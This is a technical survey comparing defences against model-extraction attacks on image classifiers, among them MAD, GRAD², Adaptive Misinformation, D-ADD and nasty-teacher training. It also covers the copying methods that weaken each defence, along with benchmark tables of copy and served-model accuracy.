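MAD spends most of its running time computing G. Each row requires its own backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient, so the work grows with the number of classes. On Nvidia's V100 chip, Orekondy and colleagues measured 9 milliseconds for a defended CIFAR10 answer and 2 milliseconds for an undefended one. On Caltech256, a defended answer took 816 milliseconds and an undefended one took 5. A smaller surrogate reduced the defended Caltech256 time to about 300 milliseconds.

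Gradient redirection needs only the K values in Gz. One backward pass through the surrogate gives Gᵀỹ, whose inner product with z is a single number. Because this number is linear in ỹ, its derivative with respect to ỹ is Gz. A second backward pass, through the computation of the first, gives all K values at once. Mazeika and colleagues call this double backpropagation and say it takes about as much computation as three extra forward passes, regardless of the number of classes.

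They timed both methods on an Nvidia A40, with these results in seconds per answer.

| Task | MAD | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| CUB200 | 2.66 | 0.42 |

GRAD² is four to six times as fast, a smaller advantage than the theory suggests for 200 classes. Its running time also rises sevenfold between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although the number of passes stays the same, so the implementation must take time that the number of passes doesn't account for. Zhao and colleagues list heavy computation and careful tuning as drawbacks of this whole family of defences.

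The difference would matter more for models that choose among tens of thousands of words. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that, for such models, a general-purpose method for solving the linear program could need over 10 gigabytes just to store the constraints for one answer. They also describe a less demanding workaround by Wallace, Stern and Song for machine translation, in which the provider samples several candidate outputs and returns the one that would most disturb the copy. The provider checks only those candidates, so it may miss the best alteration.

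### A better surrogate and a shared direction

MAD chooses a new direction for each picture, so two alterations may push the copy in opposite directions and cancel, as can happen with random noise. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this by using the same z, a vector of ones, for every answer, so that each alteration is meant to raise all the copy's parameters together. This direction has no special meaning, but using it every time harms the copy because the small pushes add up instead of averaging out like independent noise. In their tests, this shared target worked substantially better than one that points away from each clean update.

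The copy follows the shared direction only if alterations computed on the surrogate also work on the copy. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues measured how much closer the copy's updates came to the target direction when the provider returned altered answers instead of clean ones. Alterations computed on untrained surrogates, the kind MAD uses, transferred very poorly. The best surrogates were trained, like the copy, on the served model's answers to the copier's queries. Surrogates trained on the provider's training images did less well, which may explain why Orekondy and colleagues had found that training the surrogate didn't help.

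The strength of GRAD² also depended on how long the surrogate trained. The full run was 50 epochs, or passes through all the examples. Surrogates that trained longer transferred better to copies late in their training, while those stopped early transferred better to copies at an early stage. Stopping after 10 epochs gave the strongest defence in most cases, which suggests that misdirecting a copy early does more lasting harm. The final GRAD² uses a 10-epoch surrogate and the all-ones target. It remained effective when the copier used a VGG-16 instead of the surrogate's architecture.

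Besides raising errors, a target direction can plant a watermark that the provider later uses to recognise the copy. To do this, the provider sets z to the direction that would make the copy assign a chosen label to a secret picture. Mazeika and colleagues got abnormally high probabilities on such pictures, but they had given the provider the copy's exact parameters after every training step, which no real provider has.

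### The two methods under the same conditions

Mazeika and colleagues compared the defences on three classifiers, which without a defence were 94.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, 75.0% on CIFAR-100 and 81.4% on CUB200, a set of bird pictures. Some copiers queried the models with related pictures, from ImageNet categories that the researchers had matched by hand to the provider's classes. These sets contained 183,763 images for CIFAR-10, 161,653 for CIFAR-100 and 30,000 for CUB200. Other copiers used unrelated pictures, querying the CIFAR-10 model with CIFAR-100 images, the CIFAR-100 model with CIFAR-10 images and the CUB200 model with Caltech256 images.

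The table gives the copy's error in percent when the served model had lost 1, 2 and 5 points of accuracy. "Random" blends the clean vector with a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Served model and queries | No defence | Random | MAD | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, related | 9.0 | 9.8 / 10.3 / 10.6 | 12.6 / 16.4 / 22.6 | 16.4 / 21.5 / 23.4 |
| CIFAR-100, related | 35.5 | 38.5 / 38.6 / 39.8 | 43.0 / 46.8 / 49.2 | 43.4 / 47.6 / 53.0 |
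| CUB200, related | 40.3 | 48.5 / 51.4 / 56.0 | 49.6 / 52.3 / 56.0 | 54.1 / 56.4 / 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 10.2 | 12.2 / 12.8 / 14.0 | 15.1 / 18.0 / 25.9 | 17.5 / 20.5 / 22.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 44.5 | 50.9 / 52.1 / 54.5 | 52.2 / 53.6 / 58.6 | 55.2 / 59.3 / 63.7 |
| CUB200, unrelated | 41.3 | 53.8 / 58.1 / 65.1 | 55.4 / 57.7 / 62.1 | 57.9 / 60.7 / 65.2 |

GRAD² beat MAD in 17 of the 18 comparisons, sometimes by very little. With related pictures and a one-point loss in the defended model's accuracy, the error of the CIFAR-10 copy rose from 9.0% to 16.4% under GRAD² and to 12.6% under MAD. The copy was still 83.6% accurate under GRAD², compared with 93.0% for the defended model. A five-point loss would have reduced the copy's accuracy to 76.6% and the defended model's to 89.0%.

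The benefit of choosing a direction depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, both targeted methods hurt the copy, while random alterations hardly affected it. On the bird model, random alterations accounted for most of the damage. When the copier used unrelated pictures and the alterations lowered the served model's accuracy by five points, random alterations hurt the copy as much as GRAD² did and more than MAD did. A copier of the bird model has few examples of each species, so random errors are less likely to cancel out.

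In eight of nine comparisons (three tasks, each at three levels of accuracy loss for the served model), MAD raised the copy's error more when the copier used unrelated pictures than when it used related ones. This fits the idea that MAD changes labels mainly on pictures the served model is unsure about, and it implies that MAD gives less protection against a copier who has related pictures.

The next table holds the average L1 distance at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and again gives the copy's error in percent.

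| Served model and queries | No defence | Random | Reverse sigmoid | MAD | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, related | 9.0 | 9.0 / 8.7 / 9.3 | 9.0 / 9.1 / 9.3 | 8.7 / 8.7 / 9.5 | 9.5 / 10.1 / 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100, related | 35.5 | 36.2 / 36.5 / 38.5 | 36.3 / 36.8 / 38.0 | 35.9 / 36.9 / 42.6 | 36.5 / 37.7 / 44.1 |
| CUB200, related | 40.3 | 41.3 / 42.3 / 50.7 | 41.2 / 42.6 / 45.9 | 41.7 / 42.6 / 51.7 | 41.8 / 44.6 / 55.6 |
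| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 10.2 | 10.4 / 10.5 / 11.1 | 10.7 / 10.5 / 11.1 | 10.5 / 10.4 / 11.5 | 10.6 / 11.7 / 17.0 |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 44.5 | 46.5 / 47.8 / 50.6 | 46.0 / 46.9 / 50.8 | 45.1 / 46.7 / 52.0 | 46.3 / 48.0 / 56.8 |
| CUB200, unrelated | 41.3 | 43.1 / 45.2 / 57.1 | 42.7 / 44.2 / 49.7 | 43.4 / 47.6 / 57.1 | 42.5 / 46.1 / 58.3 |

At a distance of 0.1, none of the four defences raised the copy's error by much more than two points on any task, and under MAD the CIFAR-10 copy trained on related pictures had a slightly lower error than with no defence. GRAD² began to raise the copy's error seriously at 0.5. A provider that promises honest users nearly accurate probabilities therefore gets almost no protection from any of these methods.

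The tables together also show that a one-point loss of accuracy can accompany a large change in the probabilities. Under GRAD², the CIFAR-10 copier with related pictures had an error of 15.5% at an average distance of 0.5 and 16.4% at a one-point loss of accuracy. The one-point setting must therefore have changed the answers the copier received by a little more than 0.5 on average. If the provider alters an answer with a top probability of 0.99 by that much, the top probability drops to about 0.74, unless the top class is the one it raises. The label stays the same, so accuracy barely changes, but the letter-sorting company, with its threshold of 0.80, would have to send that letter to a clerk.

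A copier that trains only on labels does worse than one that trains on the full probability vectors when the defence is weak, but keeps more of its accuracy when the defence is strong. Mazeika and colleagues tested label-only copying with unrelated pictures on the two CIFAR tasks and found a higher error than with the full vectors in most settings, which they take as evidence that GRAD² is robust. But a copier can train both ways and keep the better copy, so at large budgets the label-only copy's error is the one that matters.

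They don't report testing copiers who exploit the fixed target. A copier who knows that z is a vector of ones could remove the part of each training update that points in that direction. This would cancel the intended push, though not the other effects of learning from wrong probabilities.

### Why MAD looks weaker than in its own paper

MAD's best-known result comes from MNIST, a dataset Mazeika and colleagues did not use. MAD lowered the copy's accuracy there by 29 points and the served model's by less than one. The copier in that test sent only pictures of handwritten letters, so it had to learn about digits from the digit probabilities the served model gave to letters. A copier who sends photographs of the kinds of object the served model classifies gets much better evidence, and a modest alteration does less to spoil it.

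The two papers' results for the bird classifier are closer than they seem. Orekondy and colleagues reduced the copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9%, while the served model lost two points of accuracy. With unrelated pictures and the same loss, Mazeika and colleagues reduced their copy's accuracy from 58.7% to 42.3%, a smaller drop only because their undefended copy started lower. With related pictures, the MAD copy's accuracy was still 47.7%.

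CIFAR-10 offers the clearest evidence about the effect of the training recipe. Both papers queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 photographs, and the served models were about equally accurate, at 92.0% and 94.0%. Yet without a defence, the copy reached 78.7% in the 2020 paper and 89.8% in the 2022 one. The later copier used a different network and a more refined recipe, with stronger momentum (which blends each update with earlier ones), weight decay (which keeps parameters small) and a learning rate that falls smoothly towards zero. Such a recipe also lets a copy average over more answers before it settles, so it may well weaken MAD. Neither paper varies the recipe alone, so its contribution is uncertain.

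The budgets also differ. On MNIST, MAD needed an L1 distance of 0.95 to bring the copy's accuracy below 80%, but the second table only covers distances up to 0.5, so MAD's weak results there don't contradict the original result. A provider willing to alter its answers by a distance of nearly 1 could still expect MAD to reduce the copy's accuracy more than that table shows, though the answers would lose information in a way that accuracy doesn't measure.

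### Seeing the copier's queries in advance

GRAD² had one advantage over MAD in the comparison because its surrogate had trained on the copier's own queries before the provider returned any altered answers. Mazeika and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the copier sends all its queries in one batch and starts training afterwards. In the CIFAR-10 test with related pictures, the provider would have had to collect 183,763 images and train a surrogate on them before replying, whereas an ordinary prediction service replies to each query within a second or so.

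The provider would also have to know which queries belong to the copier. Spreading queries over many accounts could weaken a defence whose surrogate trains on one customer's queries, though it doesn't help a copier against MAD. If the provider trains the surrogate on every customer's queries instead, the copier's pictures may be a small part of the training data, and the surrogate will resemble the copy less.

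Mazeika and colleagues suggest continual learning, in which the provider keeps updating the surrogate as queries arrive. The provider would then use a poor surrogate to alter its earliest answers, and couldn't take them back. A copier could also change the source of its pictures halfway through. Their tables cover only the batch version, so it isn't known how much protection would remain. In their surrogate experiments, an untrained surrogate gave a weaker defence, so some of the lead over MAD must come from seeing the queries in advance.

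*BODAME* (2021) offers some evidence that a surrogate can cope with queries it has not seen. It treats the defence as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. The provider chooses how to answer while allowing for the copy that a copier would then train. The provider solves this problem once and uses the resulting model for all later queries. In *BODAME*'s experiments, the defence still worked against copies trained on new queries. Its theory covers copiers who use kernel methods (a family of simpler learners) or stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks in small steps. The result makes it more plausible that a surrogate prepared in advance can work, but it doesn't establish that GRAD²'s surrogate would transfer as well.

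### Later work

Researchers have since mostly looked for alternatives to these defences or ways to reverse them. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) objects that MAD reduces accuracy for honest users, and builds the defence into the served model's parameters instead. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a copier who tries to recover the unaltered answers by querying several modified versions of each picture and averaging the results. *QUEEN* (2024) names two attacks that learn to reverse an alteration, D-DAE and pBayes, as the greatest threats to its own defence. Neither Orekondy and colleagues nor Mazeika and colleagues tested their methods against a copier trained to reverse them.

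*Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a different kind of defence for language models, still lists MAD among the methods that harm honest users at stronger settings. It describes such methods as difficult to deploy where customers care about quality.

There has been more progress in comparing defences fairly. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, sends one fixed set of queries, applies each defence to the same clean answers, and trains fresh copies on the clean and altered answers with the same procedure, so any difference between the copies comes from the alteration. A provider could use the same design to settle the question about GRAD² by adding a condition in which the surrogate sees only the queries that have already arrived.

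## Altering only the answers to suspicious queries

MAD and GRAD² alter the answers to honest users and copiers alike, so a provider can alter them only as much as honest users will tolerate. If the provider could recognise a copier's queries, it could answer those falsely and leave the rest unaltered. Kariyappa and Qureshi tried this in Adaptive Misinformation. They observed that copiers usually lack pictures like the provider's training data, so they have to send queries unlike it, called out-of-distribution queries. A classifier tends to be less confident about these.

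### A detector and a second network

The detector flags a query as suspicious if the highest probability in the clean vector, y_max, is at or below a threshold τ. Classifiers are sometimes confident about pictures unlike any in their training data, so the provider also trains the served model on unrelated pictures, with an extra loss term that pushes its output for them towards equal probabilities. This technique, outlier exposure, widens the gap in confidence between familiar and unrelated pictures, but it requires retraining the served model. Kariyappa and Qureshi used ImageNet photographs as the unrelated pictures for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and indoor scenes for a classifier of 17 kinds of flower. *SAME* (2023) warns that detectors built this way perform poorly when the copier's real queries differ much from the unrelated pictures used in training.

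The false answers come from a second network, which the provider trains on its own labelled pictures with the loss

−ln(1 − m_c),

where m_c is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is zero when m_c is zero and grows without limit as m_c approaches 1. The network therefore learns to avoid the right answer, but nothing in the loss tells it which wrong answer to prefer.

The provider runs both networks on every query and returns a weighted mix of the clean vector y and the false vector m:

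ỹ = (1 − α)y + αm, where α = 1/(1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ))).

Like any weighted average of two valid probability vectors, the mix is itself valid.

Suppose τ is 0.60. For a clear photograph of a cat, the served model computes (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) for cat, fox and dog. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, so the exponent is 300, α is almost 0, and the customer receives the clean vector. For a photograph of a gym, the served model computes (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) and the second network computes (0.10, 0.35, 0.55). The exponent is now −150, α is almost 1, and the provider returns the second network's vector. Its L1 distance from the clean vector is 0.70, and its top label is dog instead of cat.

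With ν at 1,000, the formula is close to an on-off switch. Only answers with a y_max within about 0.005 of the threshold are noticeably mixed. At y_max = 0.601, for example, α is 0.27, and mixing (0.601, 0.250, 0.149) with the same false vector gives (0.466, 0.277, 0.257). Raising τ makes the provider falsify more answers. (The paper says that lowering τ does this, which contradicts its own formula.)

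### What it did to copies

Kariyappa and Qureshi report in their abstract that Adaptive Misinformation lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 40% while the served model lost less than 0.5%. In their most striking comparison, on a flower classifier, the served model was about 91% accurate under either defence, but a Knockoff Nets copy reached 63.6% under MAD and 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation. The undefended classifier was 98.2% accurate, so honest users lost about seven points of accuracy, far more than the abstract's figure.

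Training on labels alone gets around reverse sigmoid, but against Adaptive Misinformation it made the Knockoff Nets copies worse, as expected, because the provider also falsifies the top label. When the copier used Jacobian augmentation instead, training on labels sometimes produced better copies, and Adaptive Misinformation then did only as well as MAD or slightly better.

Kariyappa and Qureshi say their defense outperforms MAD partly because it takes false vectors from a separate network, and these reveal much less about the clean vectors. MAD blends its alteration into the clean vector, so the two remain correlated. Even when the researchers strengthened MAD's alterations until the served model's accuracy fell to zero, copies of the digit and flower classifiers were still about 50% accurate.

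Running a second network also takes little time compared with computing gradients. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* timed the defences on a CIFAR-10 classifier. A query took 0.10 milliseconds without a defence, 0.14 with Adaptive Misinformation, 4.09 with GRAD² and 58 with MAD.

### When the copier has similar pictures

A copier who knows about the defence can keep only the confident answers, which are likely to be genuine. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that few of a copier's queries get genuine answers, so this copier would have to send many more queries. A provider could then block customers who send mostly unfamiliar pictures. It could also disguise the false answers by making them more confident, or the genuine ones less confident, until both have the same range of confidence.

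The share of genuine answers the copier gets depends on the task. *D-ADD* tested a simple confidence threshold, the type of trigger that Adaptive Misinformation uses. When set to accept 95% of honest queries, this threshold also accepted 5% of the clothing pictures a copier sent to a digit classifier, 34% of the CIFAR-100 photographs sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 60% of the CIFAR-10 photographs sent to a CIFAR-100 classifier. At 34%, a copier with 50,000 queries would get 17,000 genuine answers, probably for the pictures that most resemble the provider's own classes. Outlier exposure should lower these rates, but how much depends on the pictures used.

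Mazeika and colleagues tested Adaptive Misinformation in the same comparison as GRAD². The table gives the copy's error in percent when the served model had lost 1, 2 and 5 points of accuracy.

| Served model and queries | Adaptive Misinformation | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 12.7 / 14.3 / 21.7 | 17.5 / 20.5 / 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, related | 10.4 / 11.9 / 16.3 | 16.4 / 21.5 / 23.4 |
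| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 47.6 / 51.0 / 60.2 | 55.2 / 59.3 / 63.7 |
| CIFAR-100, related | 38.2 / 40.6 / 46.6 | 43.4 / 47.6 / 53.0 |
| CUB200, unrelated | 64.7 / 70.6 / – | 57.9 / 60.7 / 65.2 |
| CUB200, related | 53.8 / 58.6 / 66.8 | 54.1 / 56.4 / 60.7 |

On the bird classifier, with unrelated pictures and a one-point loss of accuracy, Adaptive Misinformation was clearly a better defence than GRAD², with a copy error of 64.7% against 57.9%. With related pictures the two were about equal, at 53.8% and 54.1%. Copies of the undefended model had almost the same error in both cases (41.3% and 40.3%), so switching to related pictures reduced the error added by Adaptive Misinformation from 23 points to 14. At an accuracy loss of two or five points, Adaptive Misinformation was ahead even with related pictures. On the two CIFAR tasks it trailed GRAD² at every level of accuracy loss, whichever pictures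 the copier used.

The entry is missing because the average L1 distance exceeded 1.0, the cutoff that Mazeika and colleagues applied to all the defences. That average is taken over the copier's queries. It roughly indicates how much honest users' answers change when a defence alters every answer, but a selective defence is meant to change the copier's answers a great deal. The cutoff may therefore have excluded a setting in which most honest users still received unaltered probabilities.

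Researchers disagree about how often a copier would have pictures like the provider's. *D-ADD* argues that anyone with enough pictures from the provider's distribution could train a comparable model without stealing one. This overlooks the cost of labels. A hospital may have thousands of scans but no money to pay specialists to label them, and a served model would label them for a few dollars. *ADS-C* (2026) calls detection that looks for unfamiliar queries futile against copiers who have such data, and *MISLEADER* (Cheng, 2025) proposes a defence that does not assume a copier's queries will be unfamiliar.

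### Switching on confidence without a second network

*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, from 2023, objects that Adaptive Misinformation needs an extra network and lowers accuracy whenever it mistakes an honest query for a copier's. Its own method, Deception, keeps the confidence switch but uses it to turn reverse sigmoid on and off:

ỹ = N(y − βα(s(γ s⁻¹(y)) − ½)), where α = s(ν(y_max − β)).

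As before, s is the sigmoid, β is the strength of the alteration and γ shapes the curve. N rescales the entries to sum to 1. The threshold equals β, and ν is again 1,000.

According to the paper, the design alters uncertain answers and adds hardly any noise to confident ones. When a well-trained model is unsure, its answer is probably wrong already, so altering it should reduce accuracy only slightly. In the printed formula, however, α is near 1 when y_max is above the threshold, so the provider alters the confident answers and returns the uncertain ones clean. With β = 0.7 and γ = 0.2, the confident vector (0.90, 0.099, 0.001) becomes (0.68, 0.14, 0.17), exactly as under reverse sigmoid, while (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) stays unchanged. Since honest users send most of the pictures that the model is confident about, they would receive most of the altered vectors.

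The formula would also preserve accuracy, though for a different reason. Reverse sigmoid changes the top label only when the top class has a low probability. Before rescaling, it lowers the top probability by at most β/2 and raises a near-zero probability to at most β/2, so a class that started above β stays on top. The formula doesn't alter answers with lower top probabilities, so for β up to 1 and γ below 1 it shouldn't change any labels.

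The experimental results don't quite fit the formula. They show small losses in served accuracy, and they include values of β up to 1.5, where the threshold would exceed any possible probability and the formula would alter nothing. The tested code may instead implement the method as the prose describes it.

Both defences made the copies less accurate. With the served model losing at most one point of accuracy and its probabilities changed by an average L1 distance of at most 0.9, Deception raised a traffic-sign copy's error from 7.2% to 21.7%, while Adaptive Misinformation raised it to 12.0%. On CIFAR-10, the copy's error rose from 18.0% to 21.9% with Deception and 19.9% with Adaptive Misinformation. On the bird classifier, Adaptive Misinformation produced the higher error, 88.9% compared with 85.6%. All of these copiers trained on the probabilities they received, so the results don't cover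 copying from labels alone.

### Other ways to recognise a copier

Later selective defences differ from earlier ones mostly in how they detect suspicious queries. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists CIP (2023) and AdvFT (2024). CIP flags queries by an energy score computed from the logits and adds a traceable watermark to its false answers. AdvFT alters the network's internal features for out-of-distribution queries.

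*D-ADD* judges a customer's recent queries together. For each account, the provider stores the internal features of the last 16 or 32 pictures, sorted by predicted class. It compares their mean and covariance with those of the training pictures in the same class, and if the weighted total of the differences is too large, it returns a random answer. A single odd picture counts for little. In *D-ADD*'s tests the copiers used Knockoff Nets, and the copies reached these accuracies in percent. (EDM is an ensemble of models trained to disagree about unfamiliar pictures.)

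| Served model | Copier's pictures | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | EDM | CIP | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 97.2 | 83.5 | 51.3 | 87.2 | 10.2 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 48.7 | 27.5 | 15.3 | 31.4 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.1 | 77.2 | 68.5 | 75.6 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 32.8 | 3.2 |
| Flower-17 | Indoor scenes | 82.4 | 27.2 | 30.2 | 12.9 | 6.9 |

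D-ADD reduced the copies' accuracy to nearly the level of guessing, while the served models lost less than half a point of accuracy. The table doesn't give the served models' accuracy under the other defences, so we can't tell which defence best balances protection against lost accuracy. Adaptive Misinformation gave no protection on CIFAR-100, the task where the plain confidence threshold let through 60% of the copier's queries.

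If a defense judges each account separately, a copier can try to evade it by opening more accounts. D-ADD fills each new account's window with training pictures so that honest new users get genuine answers, so a copier's first few queries probably get them too. If each account could get ten genuine answers before raising suspicion, a copier would need 5,000 accounts to collect 50,000. *D-ADD* acknowledges this weakness but expects the cost of so many accounts, and limits on opening them, to deter copiers.

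*Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks queries for signs that a generator network made the picture. In the paper's tests, Adaptive Misinformation did little against copiers who generate their own queries. The accuracy of the strongest CIFAR-10 copy fell only from 94.0% to 88.2%, while the served model lost 0.9 points. Model-Guardian reduced the same copy's accuracy to 14.9% without reducing the served model's. It answers a suspicious query by adding the same constant to every probability and rescaling. With a constant of 1, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) becomes (0.43, 0.30, 0.28). This doesn't change the ranking, so it wouldn't by itself stop a copier who trains on labels. The copiers in these tests had planned to send 20 million queries, and much of the protection probably comes from another rule, which cuts off any customer who has sent 50,000 queries if more than half were suspicious.

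### Honest users with unusual pictures

A selective defence lowers accuracy most for honest users whose pictures least resemble the training data. Suppose an animal classifier receives 1,000 honest queries, of which 950 are ordinary photographs and 50 are grainy night pictures from a researcher's wildlife camera. Without a defence, the model classifies 35 of the 50 night pictures correctly. With Adaptive Misinformation, the provider flags 30 of the 50 and returns wrong answers for them, including 18 that the model would have classified correctly. The researcher's accuracy drops from 70% to 34%. Accuracy over all 1,000 queries drops by only 1.8 percentage points, and the loss might not appear at all on a test set of ordinary photographs.

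Kariyappa and Qureshi's accuracy requirement covers only inputs drawn from the provider's distribution, so a provider could meet it in full and still fail this researcher. The researcher also loses the warning in the clean vector (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), which shows the model's low confidence. If the provider sharpens its false answers to hide them from copiers, (0.10, 0.35, 0.55) might become (0.00, 0.14, 0.86), and a user who accepts anything above 0.80 would accept a wrong answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi concede that their defence is unsuitable where users rely on the confidence of a prediction.

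*D-ADD* measured part of this problem by testing detectors on honest pictures from a different source. It used digits from USPS, a noisier collection than MNIST, for the digit classifier, and STL-10 photographs of the nine kinds of object the two datasets share for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The table shows how often the plain confidence threshold ranked a random honest query more trustworthy than a random query from the copier (guessing would give 50%), and the share of the copier's queries it let through when set to accept 95% of honest ones.

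| Served model | Honest pictures | Ranked correctly | Copier's queries let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Same source | 98.7% | 5% |
| MNIST | USPS | 81.9% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same source | 89.1% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 77.4% | 58% |

To keep serving 95% of the unusual queries, the provider would have to answer more than half of the copier's queries truthfully. If it kept the stricter threshold that suits ordinary pictures, it would give false answers to more of the users who send unusual ones. *D-ADD* doesn't report how accurate those users' answers would be under Adaptive Misinformation. *D-ADD*'s own account-level detector did much better, letting through 2% of the copier's queries in the USPS test and 6% in the STL-10 test. But if it wrongly flags a customer's account, that customer may get random answers to ordinary pictures as well as unusual ones.

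The harm to a misjudged customer also depends on what the provider returns. Model-Guardian leaves the ranking intact, so the wildlife researcher would still get the model's best guess for each query until the cut-off at 50,000 queries.

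## Retraining the model so that its probabilities teach less

Most of the defences described so far compute a clean probability vector and then choose what to return in its place. A provider can instead train the served model so that its ordinary softmax output works poorly for training a copy. Honest users and copiers then both receive exactly what the model computes.

### The nasty teacher

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, call such a model a nasty teacher. The provider first trains a normal model and freezes it. It then trains a second network, usually with the same architecture, to minimise

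−ln q_c − ωτ² KL(q^τ ‖ p^τ).

In this loss, q is the new network's vector, p is the frozen model's vector, and c is the correct class. The superscript τ marks vectors computed at temperature τ. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps the correct class's probability highest. The second term has a minus sign, so minimizing the loss pushes the network's output away from the frozen model's, with a strength set by the weight ω.

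The network can satisfy both terms by redistributing probability among the wrong classes. Suppose that for a picture of a cat, the normal model returns 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for fox, and 0.10 for dog, while the new one returns 0.55, 0.01, and 0.44. The cross-entropy rises from 0.36 to 0.60, but the KL divergence is 0.49, so with ω and τ both at 1 the total loss falls from 0.36 to 0.11. Cat is still the top label, but dog is now a close second and fox is near zero.

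The temperature determines how much the unlikely classes affect the divergence. If the logits for cat, fox and dog are 10, 2 and 0, then fox and dog have probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.00005, and swapping them hardly changes the divergence. At a temperature of 4 they have probabilities of 0.11 and 0.07, so swapping them changes it more. Copiers often flatten the served vectors in the same way before training on them. Ma and colleagues set τ to 4 for CIFAR-10, and to 20 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Copies generally did worse when the copier used a higher temperature, but the defence also worked against copiers who used the probabilities as served.

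The table gives accuracy in percent. "Trained alone" means that the copy's network learned from the true labels without the served model.

| Dataset | Served model, normal → nasty | Copy's network | Trained alone | Copy of normal model | Copy of nasty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1 → 94.6 | Plain five-layer network | 86.6 | 87.8 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4 → 77.4 | ResNet-18 | 77.4 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
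| CIFAR-100 | 77.4 → 77.4 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4 → 77.4 | MobileNetV2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 3.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 62.8 → 60.2 | ShuffleNetV2 | 55.7 | 57.9 | 42.7 |

The served models lost up to 2.6 points of accuracy, although the paper's introduction puts the loss below one point. The damage to the copies varied far more. A copy using MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, fell to 3.5% accuracy, while a ResNet-18 copy of the same model was about four points less accurate than a copy of the normal model.

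These attackers had the provider's training pictures and their true labels, which someone copying a model usually lacks. Their loss gave a weight of 0.9 to the served model's probability vectors and 0.1 to the labels. They could have trained a decent classifier on the labels alone, so the defence succeeds in this setting if copying the served model produces a worse classifier than that.

### How attackers learned from nasty teachers

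Later in 2021, Kundu, Sun and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*, used the served vectors to train only the early layers of the copy. They attached an extra classifier halfway through the network and trained it on those vectors, then trained the final classifier on the true labels. The accuracy of a MobileNetV2 copy of a nasty CIFAR-100 model rose from 7.1% to 66.6%. But the same network reached 69.2% when trained without a teacher, so the gain came mostly from disregarding the served vectors.

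Larger copies sometimes did better than the same networks trained alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-18 copy reached 65.8% accuracy, compared with 63.1% when trained alone. Some of that gain may have come from another part of the method, in which the final classifier is also used to train an earlier layer of the same network. Kundu and colleagues also found that copying in two stages doesn't remove the defence. A ResNet-18 trained on a nasty model's answers scored 72.5%, and a second ResNet-18 trained on the first one's answers scored 71.0%, well below the 77.6% it reached when trained alone.

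Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, repaired the probability vectors before training on them. Their simpler method flattens each vector with a high temperature, typically 50 or more, and blends the result with the true label. At a temperature of 50, the vector (0.55, 0.01, 0.44) becomes about (0.34, 0.32, 0.34). Averaging that with the true label, cat, written as (1, 0, 0), gives about (0.67, 0.16, 0.17), so the probability of dog is no longer close to that of cat.

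In their second method, the attacker also uses nasty training. The attacker trains a new model to classify correctly while differing from the nasty one, then another that differs from the new one, and averages the outputs of the whole sequence. The models' false peaks are in different places, so averaging weakens them and leaves the resemblances that the models share. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the KL divergence between the attacker's output and the original model's from 14.6 to 5.8.

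With this method, the accuracy of a MobileNetV2 copy of the nasty CIFAR-100 model rose from 3.2% to 71.1%. MobileNetV2 scored 68.9% when trained without copying and 72.8% as a copy of the normal model, so the attacker recovered a little over half of the accuracy gain from copying. A ShuffleNetV2 copy of the nasty model reached 75.2%, slightly above its score as a copy of the normal model.

A smaller test comes closer to real copying because the attacker had the provider's pictures but no labels. Flattening raised the accuracy of a ShuffleNetV2 copy on CIFAR-100 from 64.4% to 74.2%, almost the 74.4% it reached with labels and an undefended model. Nasty training therefore provided almost no protection against a copier who has suitable pictures.

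The results with labels are harder to interpret because label smoothing, an ordinary training technique that spreads a little probability over the wrong classes, can improve a network without any teacher. At a very high temperature every served vector is nearly flat, so blending it with the true label amounts to label smoothing. Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, therefore count a model as undistillable only if no copy outperforms the same network trained with label smoothing. They report that every earlier defence they tried, including nasty teachers and MAD, fails this test.

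Ye and colleagues try to make the served model return the same probability vector for every picture in a class. During training, they add a penalty for the average KL divergence between each vector and the mean vector of its class. If the model returns (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for one cat and (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) for another, the mean is (0.80, 0.09, 0.11) and the penalty is about 0.05 nats. The penalty is zero if both cats get the same vector. Since a copier can rescale the vectors of each class at a different temperature, they train with the temperatures that make the penalty largest. They report that none of the copying methods they tested beat label smoothing, and that the served models became more accurate than normally trained ones.

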